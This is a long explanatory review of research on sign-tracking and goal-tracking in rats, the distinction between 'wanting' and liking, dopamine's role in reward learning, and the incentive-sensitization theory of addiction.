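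A third of the sample are intermediates. These rats switch between the lever and the cup from trial to trial, and on about half of the trials they visit both within the same 8 seconds. Many studies exclude them, which makes rats seem more sharply divided into two groups than they are in the full population. One experiment found that lever responses differed from cup responses in the same ways regardless of which rats made them. This suggests that both processes occur in every rat and that the groups differ in the balance between them.

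Meyer and colleagues nevertheless regard the tendency as a lasting trait. In their laboratory the three groups stayed distinct for up to 22 days of training, and in unpublished data sign-tracking survived a six-week break. In the alcohol experiments, however, 13 of the 32 rats that ended as sign-trackers had earlier scored as goal-trackers. By the fifteenth session these 13 were pressing the lever as often as the rats that had favoured it from early on, and they too worked for it in the nose-poke tests. In *Dorsomedial Striatum (DMS) CB1R Signaling Promotes Pavlovian Devaluation Sensitivity*, goal-trackers and intermediates as a group also shifted towards the lever over 12 days of training with food, as they had in several earlier studies.

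An index measured on day 5 may therefore classify some rats while their behaviour is still changing. It predicts behaviour over the following days well enough to be useful, but a rat labelled a "goal-tracker" may later switch to the lever.

The proportions also vary from batch to batch. In the 2014 experiments, all run in the same laboratory with a cut-off of 0.4, one batch of 47 rats contained 29 sign-trackers and 7 goal-trackers, while another of 192 contained 80 and 65. Meyer and colleagues had noticed considerable variation between suppliers, and between shipments from the same supplier, and suggested breeding practices, handling and age at weaning as possible causes. Fitzpatrick, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2013) also studied rats from different vendors and colonies, in *Variation in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Behavior*. A figure such as "35% sign-trackers" therefore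 describes one laboratory's rats under one procedure.

Both heredity and upbringing seem to affect whether a rat becomes a sign-tracker or a goal-tracker. Lines of rats bred for a different trait also differ in sign-tracking. Hardship before weaning and isolation after it make sign-tracking more common, while growing up in a cage with plenty to explore makes goal-tracking more common.

The trait's links to other behavior are less certain. Meyer and colleagues cite evidence that sign-trackers tend to be impulsive and to seek novelty, although impulsive action shares only about 15% of its variance with attraction to the cue. Later work used heterogeneous stock rats, a population bred to be genetically diverse. *Incentive salience attribution, “sensation-seeking” and “novelty-seeking” are independent traits* reports no common trait behind the three tendencies in its title, and *Sensitivity to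 food and cocaine cues are independent traits* reports that sensitivity to food cues is independent of sensitivity to cocaine cues. The second result is some evidence against the view that sign-tracking to a food lever reveals a general susceptibility to reward cues.

### Females and males

The 1,878 rats in the 2012 sample were all male, as were the rats in the alcohol experiments. Studies of both sexes have often found more sign-tracking in females. Hakus, Foo and colleagues (2025), in *Sex-associated differences in incentive salience and drinking behaviour in a rodent model*, found females more likely to sign-track and males more likely to goal-track. The heterogeneous stock study of food and cocaine cues also found higher index scores in females, though both sexes included many sign-trackers, goal-trackers and intermediates. In *Altered Cortico-Subcortical Network After Adolescent Alcohol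 Exposure Mediates Behavioral Deficits*, females pressed the lever more often, sooner and on more trials than males, but the sexes did not differ reliably in how they visited the place where sucrose was delivered.

The difference between the sexes can depend on when they are tested. In the 12-day experiment with food, males and females scored alike at first. Females scored higher on days 8 and 9, but the gap had closed by the last day. The sexes may therefore differ partly in how soon they turn to the lever, and a single early measurement could make that look like a fixed difference.

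Hakus and colleagues also found more sign-tracking among rats that drank heavily. But *Alcohol-Preferring Rats Show Goal Oriented Behaviour to Food Incentives* reports that rats bred to prefer alcohol sign-tracked less than rats from a non-preferring line and spent more time at the food cup. The two results are compatible if a bred preference for alcohol and heavy drinking in ordinary rats have different causes, but they contradict any simple rule that rats fond of alcohol are sign-trackers.

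### A lever and a tone

Whether a rat sign-tracks depends on the cue as well as the rat. Rats seldom approach a sound that signals food, even when they can tell where it comes from, as with Cleland and Davey's clicker.

Meyer, Cogan and Robinson first classified 47 rats with the lever and then trained them with an 8-second tone before each pellet. Every rat learned to go to the cup when the tone sounded, and a rat's index with the lever did not predict how often it went (the correlation was −0.06). The researchers then let the rats poke a port to hear the tone. The rats worked for the tone, and goal-trackers did so as much as sign-trackers. With only seven goal-trackers, this experiment could easily have missed a difference. However, a later experiment also found no difference between 80 sign-trackers and 65 goal-trackers, though some of these rats received amphetamine before the test.

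In another experiment, the tone and the lever came on together before each pellet. All three groups later worked equally hard for the tone, but sign-trackers and intermediates worked harder than goal-trackers for the lever. Because each rat had both cues paired with the same pellets, a general difference in learning or in appetite for pellets can't explain the result. Overall, the rats worked harder for the lever than for the tone, though the tone test always came first, which may have affected this.

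Perhaps goal-trackers respond to whatever comes last before the food, such as the sound of the lever withdrawing, and have no time to approach it. To test this, the experimenters played two different sounds, one after the other, before each pellet. Rats worked harder for the later sound, but this was equally true of sign-trackers and goal-trackers.

Goal-trackers, then, can treat a cue as worth working for, since they work for a tone they never approach. Rats in the alcohol experiments did the opposite and kept seizing a lever they had stopped working to produce, so either of the first two marks of incentive salience can appear without the other. The finding also limits what either label can mean, because a rat that ignores the lever may still work for another signal of the same food. Sounds may attract some other species. In 1937 Karl Zener described dogs free to move about while a bell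 signalled food. Some took a small but definite step towards the bell before backing up to eat, others glanced at it and then stared at the food pan, and a few looked back and forth between the two.

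## Wanting and liking a reward

A rat that gnaws a lever before each pellet may enjoy the lever, or the lever may attract it without giving pleasure. Neither approach nor a nose-poke test can distinguish these possibilities, because both show only how hard the rat pursues the lever. For a long time few researchers looked for a difference, because most assumed that animals pursue things to the degree that they enjoy them. The psychologist Kent Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that he and his colleagues believed this too until the late 1980s. They changed their minds after studying how rats react to sugar when their brains have lost most of their dopamine, a chemical that some nerve cells use to signal to others.

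### Attraction, pleasure and conscious desire

In ordinary speech, wanting something means consciously desiring a goal one could state, such as passing an exam. Incentive salience requires only that a reward or cue stand out and attract, without any such goal. According to *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice*, how strongly a cue attracts depends on its past association with the reward and the current state of the brain's dopamine systems, so the same cue can attract someone more on one day than another.

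Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson call this attraction "wanting", with quotation marks to distinguish it from ordinary wanting. Liking is the pleasure a reward gives when the animal consumes it. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, also put "liking" in quotation marks, because they mean a basic brain reaction that usually produces conscious pleasure but can occur without it.

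Conscious desire, liking and incentive salience can each occur without the other two. A smoker who has sincerely resolved to quit consciously wants to avoid cigarettes, though abstinence has no taste to enjoy and doesn't draw attention as an open packet does. A rat with almost no dopamine reacts to sugar in its mouth with the usual signs of pleasure, but it will starve with food in front of it. Cocaine users have worked for a dose so low that they felt nothing and thought it was a placebo.

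### Measuring pleasure without pursuit

The taste reactivity test puts the taste straight into the mouth, so the animal doesn't have to pursue it. On the day they are born, before they can fake an expression, babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Apes, monkeys and rats make related movements. To test a rat, Berridge and Robinson fit a thin tube that opens inside its mouth and place the rat in a chamber with a transparent floor. They infuse one millilitre of solution over a minute and film the rat's face from below in a mirror.

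They then score the film in slow motion, sometimes frame by frame. They count tongue protrusions and paw licks as signs of pleasure, and gapes, chin rubs, face washing and flailing forelimbs as signs of disgust. Ordinary mouth movements count as neither. A gape is brief, but a rat may lick its paws for many seconds, so the scorers count every gape and score paw licking in five-second blocks. This stops the most common movements from dominating the totals.

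The reactions depend on more than the chemistry of the solution. Hunger increases the signs of pleasure at a food, and pairing a taste with illness replaces them with signs of disgust. However, the test only covers tastes, so it can't measure how much a rat enjoys an injection of cocaine. Cues for pleasant tastes can prompt some of the same reactions, so a cue may give the animal some pleasure as well as attract it.

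### Rats with almost no dopamine

In the 1980s the leading theory was that dopamine produced pleasure. Roy Wise, who proposed the theory and later withdrew it, argued that animals work less for food after a dopamine-blocking drug because food and its cues no longer please them. If he had been right, rats without dopamine should have shown fewer signs of pleasure when they tasted sugar, and perhaps some disgust.

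Berridge and Robinson tested this with a poison that kills dopamine neurons. Their earlier experiment had destroyed about 85% of the dopamine on average, and the rats' reactions had stayed normal. But the remaining dopamine might have been enough for pleasure. For the larger study, they injected the poison into 28 rats where dopamine fibres pass on their way to the striatum, a large structure deep in the brain. They analysed the 12 rats that refused all food throughout the tests, and fed them by stomach tube to keep them alive.

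On average, these 12 rats had lost 90% of the dopamine in the main part of the striatum and 74% in the nucleus accumbens, a region at its base. Eight had lost more than 98% in the main part, and three of those had lost more than 99% in both regions. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that lost 98–99% in both regions, which fits only a few of these animals.

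The 12 rats showed as many signs of pleasure at sugar as healthy controls did. They reacted more to a strong solution than to a weak one, and showed disgust at bitter quinine. The eight with the greatest losses in the main striatum showed more signs of pleasure than the controls, an average of 5.9 against 3.3, though this difference disappeared in the three with the most complete losses. Rats with such damage can still walk, chew and swallow, and they groom at least as much as others, so an inability to move does not explain why the rats starved.

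These facial movements might be brainstem reflexes that occur without pleasure, since rats still make them after surgeons disconnect the brainstem from the forebrain. But such rats can't learn to show disgust at a pleasant taste that has made them ill, so Berridge and Robinson used this kind of learning to test whether the movements were only reflexes in dopamine-depleted rats. They gave eight of these rats a new, pleasant solution and then injected them with lithium chloride, which causes illness. After three pairings, the rats showed fewer signs of pleasure and many more of disgust, as the controls did. Among the three most depleted rats, one kept up its signs of pleasure, but all three showed more disgust.

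The depleted rats could also come to like a taste more. Diazepam, a sedative that makes food more pleasant to ordinary rats, increased their signs of pleasure at sugar. In the three most depleted rats, the average rose from 4.65 to 14.3, but the increase was not statistically reliable with so few animals. This result is weaker evidence against the reflex objection, because drugs like diazepam seem to increase liking by acting on the brainstem itself.

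Parker and colleagues raised another doubt when they found that a dopamine blocker gradually reduced signs of pleasure if a taste lasted more than a few minutes, but a joint re-examination failed to reproduce the key evidence. The test can also detect a loss of pleasure, since rats with damage to part of the ventral pallidum, a region near the striatum, show disgust even at sweet food.

Together, the experiments are strong evidence that rats don't need normal dopamine levels to enjoy sugar. They are weaker evidence about dopamine's role in learning, because the rats learned that a taste had become worse, which is very different from learning to treat a lever as attractive.

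### More pursuit without more pleasure

If dopamine drives pursuit and not pleasure, extra dopamine should make rats seek food more without enjoying it more. Berridge and Valenstein found a similar pattern when they passed a current through rats' lateral hypothalamus. The rats ate eagerly while the current was on, but they showed no more signs of pleasure at sweet tastes and, if anything, more signs of disgust. This evidence is indirect because the current affects many systems besides dopamine. Drugs that mimic dopamine also don't increase signs of pleasure, though they can change how attractive food is.

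The most extreme case uses a rod that gives mild but painful electric shocks. Rats normally avoid it after one or two encounters. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment that stimulated the amygdala when rats encountered the rod. This stimulation engages the brain's circuits for incentive salience. They report that the rats soon came back to hover over the rod, touched it again and again, climbed a barrier to reach it, and sought out cues associated with the shocks.

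Rats that received the same stimulation with sugar pursued only sugar and ignored cocaine, while rats that received it with cocaine pursued only cocaine and ignored sugar. This suggests that the stimulation made whatever it accompanied attractive, rather than simply making rats more active or less sensitive to pain. The experiment shows that attraction can separate completely from pleasure, but not how often this happens, since no rat would receive this stimulation outside a laboratory.

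Some researchers interpret the dopamine evidence differently. *Putting desire on a budget* describes work by Salamone and colleagues, who found that changing dopamine alters how much work animals will do for the food they prefer, but not which food they prefer when getting it takes no work. On this view, dopamine makes an animal less sensitive to effort without making the food more attractive. That would explain many results in which rats press a lever more or less often. It fits less well with rats that starve beside food they could simply eat, although eating takes some effort too. It is also not obvious why a lower sensitivity to effort would send a rat towards a source of pain.

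### Small sites that raise liking

In some places in the brain, a drug does increase signs of pleasure. Smith and Berridge injected tiny amounts of an opioid drug at different points in the ventral pallidum of rats. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* reports that injections in the rear half increased the rats' signs of pleasure at sugar and the amount they ate, while injections in the front half reduced both. The rear site that produced the increases measured about 0.8 cubic millimetres.

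Another of these "hedonic hotspots" lies in the upper front part of the medial shell, a subdivision of the nucleus accumbens. In *Endocannabinoid-Enhanced “Liking” in Nucleus Accumbens Shell Hedonic Hotspot Requires Endogenous Opioid Signals*, Mitchell, Berridge and Mahler (2018) increased signs of pleasure by injecting this site with anandamide, a cannabis-like substance that the body makes. The increase disappeared when they injected an opioid blocker along with it. The blocker alone had no effect, so the site's own opioid signals seem to matter for the increase but not for ordinary enjoyment of sugar. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* lists further hotspots in two areas of the cortex and adds one in the olfactory tubercle, a structure at the base of the forebrain.

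The size of these sites may help explain why strong attraction is easier to produce than strong pleasure. *Liking, wanting, and the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction* (2016) describes the systems behind "wanting", which include dopamine, as large and robust, and those behind liking as smaller and more fragile.

The opioid injections in the ventral pallidum changed eating and pleasure in the same direction, as ordinary hunger does. This fits the theory in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (Rolls, 2025). Rolls defines motivation as the state in which an animal acts to obtain a reward it anticipates, and emotion as the state that follows when the reward arrives or fails to arrive. On his theory, the same genes and brain systems define what is rewarding in both cases, so wanting and liking should normally go together.

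Berridge accepts that wanting and liking usually occur together in human life. He also says that pleasure alone gives an animal nothing to aim at, and that a full reward needs both. The disagreement is therefore limited to cases where one occurs without the other. Rolls holds that well-practised actions become habits, which involve little emotion and continue after the reward loses its value. Habit could explain some pursuit without pleasure, but it is unlikely to explain why the rats approached the shock rod, because they had no long practice in doing so.

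### Evidence from people

Robinson and Berridge cite several studies in which suppressing dopamine reduced how much people said they wanted rewards, including drugs, but not how much they said they liked them. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, gave normal liking ratings to sugar and to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes, even when they were apathetic about such rewards.

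Treatment can have the opposite effect. Up to 45% of patients on drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or binge eating. Others crave L-Dopa, the standard medicine, which the brain turns into dopamine, and take far more than prescribed. These patients don't necessarily like the medicine more than other patients. In brain scans, the amount of dopamine that L-Dopa released in them correlated with how compulsively they said they wanted the drug, but not with how much they liked it.

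Ratings measure conscious desire, but the two studies of very low doses suggest that "wanting" can operate without it. In one, Fischman let cocaine users press either of two buttons for an infusion. On one day, one button delivered salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too small to produce any feeling or any measurable change in heart rate or blood pressure. The users said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. In the other study, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine that they called a placebo, but did not work for an actual placebo.

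Both groups already had a history with the drug, and the absence of a reported feeling doesn't prove the absence of any feeling. Still, something about the drug that they couldn't report guided their choices. The opposite mismatch also occurs. *The psychology and neurobiology of addiction* (Robinson and Berridge, 2000) cites an experiment by Haney and colleagues in which the drug pergolide made cocaine users feel less high but more inclined to say "I want cocaine", while the amount they took stayed the same. What people say they want, what they enjoy and what they work for can each change separately.

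### The incentive-sensitization theory of addiction

Robinson and Berridge published their theory of addiction in 1993, partly to explain why people go back to a drug long after withdrawal has ended, and sometimes when they no longer expect to enjoy it much. The argument has four steps:

1. Repeated doses of an addictive drug, especially when spaced out, make the brain's dopamine system more reactive in susceptible individuals. This is called sensitization.
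2. Sensitization lasts for months or years after the last dose.
3. Dopamine produces "wanting", so a sensitized brain "wants" the drug more. Because the drug has regularly followed certain places, objects and people, these cues come to trigger the attraction.
4. Sensitization does not increase liking, so the gap between how much someone "wants" the drug and how much they enjoy it grows.

Work on the first step began with studies of movement. In one, Anagnostaras and Robinson gave amphetamine every three or four days to rats whose dopamine they had destroyed on one side of the brain. The drug makes such rats turn in circles, and over ten sessions the same dose produced more and more turning. The link between turning and addiction can reasonably be questioned. It rests on the assumption that the dopamine system behind the movements overlaps with the one behind reward, and on later animal studies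 in which sensitization also increased the pursuit of rewards.

Rats differ greatly in how readily they become sensitized, partly because of genes, sex hormones and stress. The theory relies on such differences to explain why most people who try a drug do not become addicted. Robinson and Berridge estimate that addiction develops in 25–40% of people who try heroin and in under 4% of those whose doctors prescribe opioids for pain.

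A sensitized system overreacts to drug cues only at particular moments, mostly in places where the person has learned to expect the drug. Flight attendants who smoke, for example, typically feel little craving during most of a long flight and begin to crave a cigarette towards its end. This dependence on place may explain some conflicting results from brain scans, since a hospital scanner is very unlike the places where people usually take cocaine.

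Some critics thought the theory required drugs to become less enjoyable, and objected that they often don't. Robinson and Berridge accept part of the blame for this reading, because a figure in their 1993 paper showed liking declining. They reply that the gap between "wanting" and liking also grows if "wanting" rises while liking stays level. In a study that followed drinkers for ten years, those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

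### Sign-trackers and drug cues

If some individuals are especially prone to find cues attractive, rats that approach a lever signaling food might also be the most affected by drug cues. In 2010 Benjamin Saunders and Terry Robinson reported that a cue paired with cocaine did more to sustain drug-taking in sign-trackers than in goal-trackers, and more to revive it after the rats had stopped.

Robinson and Berridge add that rats sign-track to cues for opioids, and that this behavior also depends on dopamine. But they describe sign-trackers as having weaker control over attention from the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps restrain impulses. A stronger response to a drug cue could therefore come from weaker restraint as well as stronger attraction.

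The link also does not hold in some populations, such as the heterogeneous stock rats. A rat's index with a food lever may help predict its response to drug cues in some laboratories, but it is not a general measure of vulnerability to addiction.

### Withdrawal and habit as rival explanations

The older explanation of addiction is that people keep taking a drug to escape the misery of being without it. In opponent-process theory, the drug sets off a pleasant process, which provokes an unpleasant one that restores the balance. With repetition, the unpleasant process grows stronger and lasts longer while the pleasant one stays the same. So the user gets less pleasure from each dose, feels worse when it wears off, and takes the drug again for relief. George Koob and colleagues have developed this account in terms of the brain's stress systems.

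Robinson and Berridge agree that many people take drugs for relief, but doubt that seeking relief is the main cause of addiction. Cocaine is highly addictive, although its withdrawal can be modest and brief. Some antidepressants cause withdrawal, yet people do not take them compulsively. Many people relapse months after withdrawal has passed. In rats that have stopped seeking heroin, a small dose of heroin restarts the seeking more effectively than a drug that causes withdrawal. The opposite would be expected if the rats mainly sought relief. Withdrawal may still matter by making drug cues more attractive, as hunger does with food cues.

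Supporters of the withdrawal account also argue that addicted people have too little dopamine activity rather than too much. Some scans show fewer D2 dopamine receptors in addicted people. Robinson and Berridge reply that heavy drug use could cause this loss, that some studies do not find it, and that people with the loss often still react strongly to drug cues.

A related objection is that rats taking cocaine for six hours or more a day at first seemed not to become sensitized. But such rats did show sensitization when researchers tested them 30 days after their last dose. Robinson and Berridge conclude that tolerance, the weakening of a drug's effect with heavy use, had hidden it until then. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a failure to find sensitization soon after heavy use no longer counts against it.

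Habit theories start from the observation that drug-taking, like other well-practised behaviour, can continue after the reward loses its value. They propose that a cue triggers the action directly, without the person having to want anything. Robinson and Berridge object that strong "wanting" could also keep someone acting after devaluation, so persistence alone doesn't identify a habit. They also point out that addicted people need a lot of ingenuity to find money and a seller, often in a new way each day, and a fixed sequence of movements couldn't do this.

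Some habit theorists have responded by proposing that addictive habits have a special "Must Do!" quality. If that quality is a motivation, their explanation is much closer to incentive salience. Trevor Robbins, one of its proponents, compares the quality to the urges of Tourette's syndrome, which he thinks are probably not motivated. Robinson and Berridge doubt that anyone experiences a relapse as a tic. But they accept that people may "want" to perform the actions of drug-taking as well as to have the drug, an idea already in their 1993 paper. This blurs the line between the two theories. A smoker who lights up after every meal might have a habit, an attraction to the act of smoking, or both.

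Other critics say that drug use remains a choice, since addicted people can resist for a while and respond to threats and incentives. Robinson and Berridge agree that addicted people aren't physically forced to take drugs. They compare addiction to severe hunger, which a person may resist many times and still give in to, because the urge changes the choice. On this view, a lapse after dozens of refusals is to be expected, because the urge returns with every cue.

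A strong urge may also persist because nothing holds it back. Mármol Contreras, Sanchez Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders*, call the theory "useful, but incomplete" for this reason. Mild frustration usually makes people try harder and severe frustration makes them give up, but they suggest that some addicted people don't give up even when severely frustrated. They acknowledge that no research has directly tested whether drug use weakens this effect of severe frustration. Their proposal and incentive sensitization could both be true, but if theirs is, the intensity of someone's drug-seeking would be a poor guide to how attractive the drug has become.

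## What dopamine does for sign-trackers and goal-trackers

Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine still show signs of enjoying sugar, so dopamine probably does something other than produce pleasure. One hypothesis is that it carries the reward prediction error and so teaches an animal which events predict reward. Another is that it gives cues their incentive salience. For a long time, these hypotheses were hard to test against each other because a cue usually begins to predict food and to attract the animal over the same trials. Researchers can test them by comparing sign-trackers with goal-trackers, because both learn when the pellet is coming but the lever attracts mainly the sign-trackers.

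### What each hypothesis predicts

The prediction-error hypothesis comes from recordings of dopamine neurons in the midbrain. Early in training, these neurons fire in a short burst when an animal receives an unexpected reward. Later they fire at the cue that predicts the reward and respond much less to the reward. The error δ changes in the same way, shrinking at the pellet and growing at the lever as the lever's value rises. If dopamine carries this error, its response should move from the pellet to the lever in every rat that learns what the lever predicts, whether the rat goes to the lever or the cup.

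If dopamine instead makes cues attractive, the dopamine response to the lever should grow mainly in sign-trackers. This hypothesis makes no clear prediction about the response to the pellet, since a rat may still want food it fully expects.

### Two lines of bred rats

Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011), in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, tested these predictions in two lines of rats. Over some twenty generations, breeders had selected one line for high activity in an unfamiliar chamber and the other for low activity. They had not selected for any response to food cues, but the active line reliably sign-tracks and the inactive line goal-tracks, so the experimenters knew before training which response each rat would probably learn. Ordinary (outbred) laboratory rats don't show this strong link between activity in a new place and sign-tracking.

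Ten rats from each line had 12 sessions with a lever and banana-flavoured pellets. Rats from the active line came to approach the lever, while those from the inactive line came to approach the cup. The two responses developed at about the same rate, though the difference in how fast contacts increased fell just short of significance (p = 0.08). In a nose-poke test with other rats from both lines, even the goal-trackers worked more for the lever than control rats that had received levers and pellets at unrelated times, but pairing the lever with pellets had a larger effect on the sign-trackers.

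The team then measured dopamine in five rats from each line over six sessions. They used fast-scan cyclic voltammetry to record from the core of the nucleus accumbens, which earlier work had linked to cue approach. An implanted carbon-fibre electrode sweeps through a range of voltages ten times a second. Dopamine at its surface gives up electrons during each sweep, and the resulting current shows how much dopamine is there. The method is fast enough to separate the response to the lever from the response to the pellet eight seconds later.

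In the sign-tracking line, the dopamine response to the lever grew over the six sessions and the response to the pellet shrank. In the goal-tracking line, both the lever and the pellet raised dopamine, but neither response changed reliably. The pellet still raised dopamine at the end of training, although by then the rats were going to the cup as soon as the lever appeared.

This difference might have been a side effect of breeding, unrelated to cue learning. The rats bred for sign-tracking are also more impulsive and more sensitive to drugs that mimic dopamine, and before training they release more dopamine in response to food. Flagel and colleagues therefore repeated the recordings in outbred rats, six sign-trackers and five goal-trackers, whose dopamine responses to food started at similar levels. They found the same two patterns, which persisted through four more sessions in the eight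 rats that continued.

The sign-trackers' results fit both hypotheses, because a prediction error would also move from the pellet to the lever. The goal-trackers' results count against a universal prediction error, because those rats had learned when food was coming and their dopamine response to it should have shrunk. But with only five goal-trackers in each set of recordings, a modest change could have gone undetected. The electrodes also sampled only one region, so goal-trackers could have an error signal elsewhere in the brain.

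It is also unclear whether the growing response to the lever caused the approach or resulted from it. Singer and colleagues (2016) covered the lever so that sign-trackers could still approach it but could not bite or handle it. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* (Roughley and Killcross, 2019) reports that the sign-trackers' dopamine then followed the pattern seen in goal-trackers. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from what sign-trackers do with the lever once they reach it. Or the covered lever may have been a poorer signal, and the rats may have learned less about it.

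### Learning while a drug blocks dopamine

To find out whether learning requires dopamine, Flagel and colleagues gave rats flupenthixol, which blocks dopamine receptors throughout the brain. They injected it an hour before each of the first seven training sessions and only saline before the eighth. The drug-free session was essential because a drug can stop a rat from acting on what it has learned.

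During the first seven sessions, the drug suppressed lever approach in the sign-tracking line and cup approach in the goal-tracking line. In session 8, the 16 treated goal-trackers went to the cup as readily as 10 goal-trackers that had never received the drug, but the 22 treated rats from the sign-tracking line behaved much as they had in session 1. Flagel and colleagues concluded that rats need dopamine to learn sign-tracking but not goal-tracking.

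The experiment covers the whole brain, so it partly answers the objection that the recordings came from one region. It shows less clearly what the sign-trackers failed to learn. If the drug had removed only the lever's attraction and left the prediction intact, these rats might have gone to the cup in session 8, as goal-trackers do. They did not develop that response either. Dopamine may be necessary for this line of rats to learn the prediction itself, or they may have little tendency to wait at the cup even if they have learned it.

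Flupenthixol also stopped both groups from performing their usual response, so dopamine contributes to goal-tracking too. Part of that contribution may be to activity in general. In rats that had already learned, the two higher doses reduced both responses, but the drug also made the rats poke their noses into an unrelated hole less often. For the learning experiment, the team chose a dose low enough to avoid much of this slowing, which may have left some dopamine receptors unblocked.

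### Blocking dopamine in trained rats

Saunders and Robinson (2012), in *The role of dopamine in the accumbens core*, avoided the general slowing by infusing flupenthixol directly into the accumbens core. They used 42 outbred rats already trained for eight days: 16 sign-trackers, 13 goal-trackers and 13 intermediates. The table gives the share of trials on which rats went first or only to the lever, and the share on which they went first or only to the cup, after saline and after the highest dose of flupenthixol.

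| Rats | Lever, saline | Lever, drug | Cup, saline | Cup, drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-trackers | 97% | 43% | 0% | 15% |
| Intermediates | 41% | 19% | 42% | 40% |
| Goal-trackers | 16% | 8% | 78% | 70% |

In all three groups, the drug roughly halved approach to the lever and had much less effect on approach to the cup. The intermediates are especially informative because they made both responses. When they visited both the lever and the cup in one trial, they tended to go to the lever first after saline and the cup first after the drug. The drug did not change how often rats checked the cup between trials, so it had not simply made them sluggish.

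Blocking dopamine can reduce sign-tracking before rats have had a chance to learn anything new. A prediction-error account would predict a gradual loss, because if the drug makes each pellet register as less than the rat expected, the lever's value should fall from trial to trial. Lever contacts did decline gradually in Saunders and Robinson's first experiment, but the drug might also have needed time to take effect. They therefore ran 11 more sign-trackers and waited 35 minutes after the infusion instead of 10. This time, lever contacts were at their lowest relative to saline from the first trial. When the experimenters later withheld the pellets, the same rats began at their normal level and slowed down over the session. Even on the fourth day without food, they started by pressing nearly as much as usual.

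The rats also seemed to remember what the lever meant. In video recordings, eight sign-trackers turned towards it on more than 90% of trials with or without the drug, but they approached it less after the drug. Approaches fell even when scorers included those without a lever press, which take about as much effort as going to the cup. This weakens the proposal that dopamine mainly helps animals to overcome effort, at least for this behaviour.

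These rats had finished learning before they received any drug, so the experiment is strong evidence that rats need dopamine to perform sign-tracking. It doesn't rule out that dopamine also plays a role in learning it.

### Levers, clicks and two kinds of receptor

Two earlier studies reduced approach to a food cup, one by blocking dopamine and the other by inactivating the accumbens, which seems to contradict the results for goal-trackers. Saunders and Robinson point out that both studies used a sound as the cue. Since goal-trackers will work for a tone as readily as sign-trackers do, a visit to the cup may sometimes reflect a cue's attraction. Dopamine could then matter for goal-tracking with some cues but not others.

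Roughley and Killcross tested this in 112 male rats from a source where more than 95% of rats sign-track to a lever. A lever signalled food for half of the rats, and a train of clicks signalled it for the other half, which went to the food cup when they heard it. The rats were injected with a dopamine blocker or saline before each of the first seven sessions and received no injections before the last five. Separate experiments used drugs that blocked both main families of dopamine receptor, D1 and D2, or only one.

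| Receptors blocked | Rats per group | Learning to approach the lever | Learning to visit the cup at the clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 and D2 (flupenthixol) | 12 | Impaired | Impaired at first, then caught up |
| D1 only (SCH39166) | 8 | Impaired | Impaired |
| D2 only (eticlopride) | 8 | Impaired | Normal |

Roughley and Killcross tentatively suggest that D1 receptors help rats learn that a cue predicts food and that D2 receptors help make the cue attractive. If they are right, each hypothesis describes part of what dopamine does.

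Their finding for flupenthixol depends on how they counted visits to the cup. When they counted only visits during the clicks, they found no lasting impairment, as Flagel and colleagues had found with the lever. But the drug had also reduced visits before the clicks began. After they subtracted those baseline visits, the treated rats started session 8 well behind the controls. The correction makes sense because a rat that visits the cup all the time has not shown that it understands the signal. Flagel and colleagues measured visits only while the lever was out, so the same subtraction might change their result.

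The disagreement may have other causes. Roughley and Killcross injected more than twice as much flupenthixol per kilogram (0.5 milligrams against 0.225), although they also used a different route and injected it closer to the session. The clicks may also have made the cup itself attractive, so that these rats were in effect sign-tracking to the cup. Roughley and Killcross think this unlikely, because blocking D2 receptors impaired learning about the lever but not about the clicks. Or the goal-tracking line may have some peculiarity that lets it learn predictions without dopamine. Testing outbred goal-trackers with a lever and a D1 blocker would help to separate these explanations.

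A later study suggests that differences in D2 receptors may help explain why rats differ from one another. Amissah, Tripi and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine receptor sensitivity and Pavlovian conditioned approach*, gave 48 male rats quinpirole, a drug that stimulates D2 receptors and makes rats move about. They excluded one outlier and split the rest at the median into strong and weak responders. The rats began lever training a week later, and the strong responders contacted the lever more often over the five days. The split did not predict visits to the cup.

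Amissah and colleagues also gave the 28 sign-trackers and goal-trackers a drug that stimulates D1 receptors. The sign-trackers moved more at the higher dose, so the difference between the two receptor types is less clear here than it was with the blockers. Rats sensitive to both drugs had the highest index scores on the last two days, but there were only six. The study is correlational. The strong D2 responders had also moved more after a saline injection, so some of the apparent receptor sensitivity may be a general tendency to be active.

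### What neurons in the accumbens do

Neurons in the accumbens receive other signals besides dopamine, so a difference in dopamine need not produce an equal difference in their firing. In *Sign Tracking and Goal Tracking Are Characterized by Distinct Patterns*, Gillis and Morrison (2019) recorded from single neurons in the core while eight male rats learned the lever task over seven days. On the last day, about half of the 122 neurons fired more when the cue came on.

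This firing was about equally strong in sign-trackers and goal-trackers, and it did not grow in either group between the first day and the last. It was stronger before quick approaches, and this difference was clearer for approaches to the cup than to the lever. The accumbens core therefore seems to take part in goal-tracking as well, even though blocking dopamine there does little to disrupt it.

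Between the first and last days, firing after the reward pellet was delivered decreased by 55% in sign-trackers and 26% in goal-trackers. The decrease in sign-trackers matches the shrinking dopamine response that Flagel and colleagues saw in them. The smaller decrease in goal-trackers suggests that their brains also registered the pellet as less surprising, though firing could decline for other reasons.

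The comparison has two weaknesses. All eight rats visited the cup to some extent, and the researchers classed those with an above-average index as sign-trackers, so the groups differed less than in most studies. The cue also combined the lever with a tone and a flashing light. Tones paired with food can appeal to both kinds of rat, so the combined cue could have hidden a difference in how their neurons respond to a lever alone.

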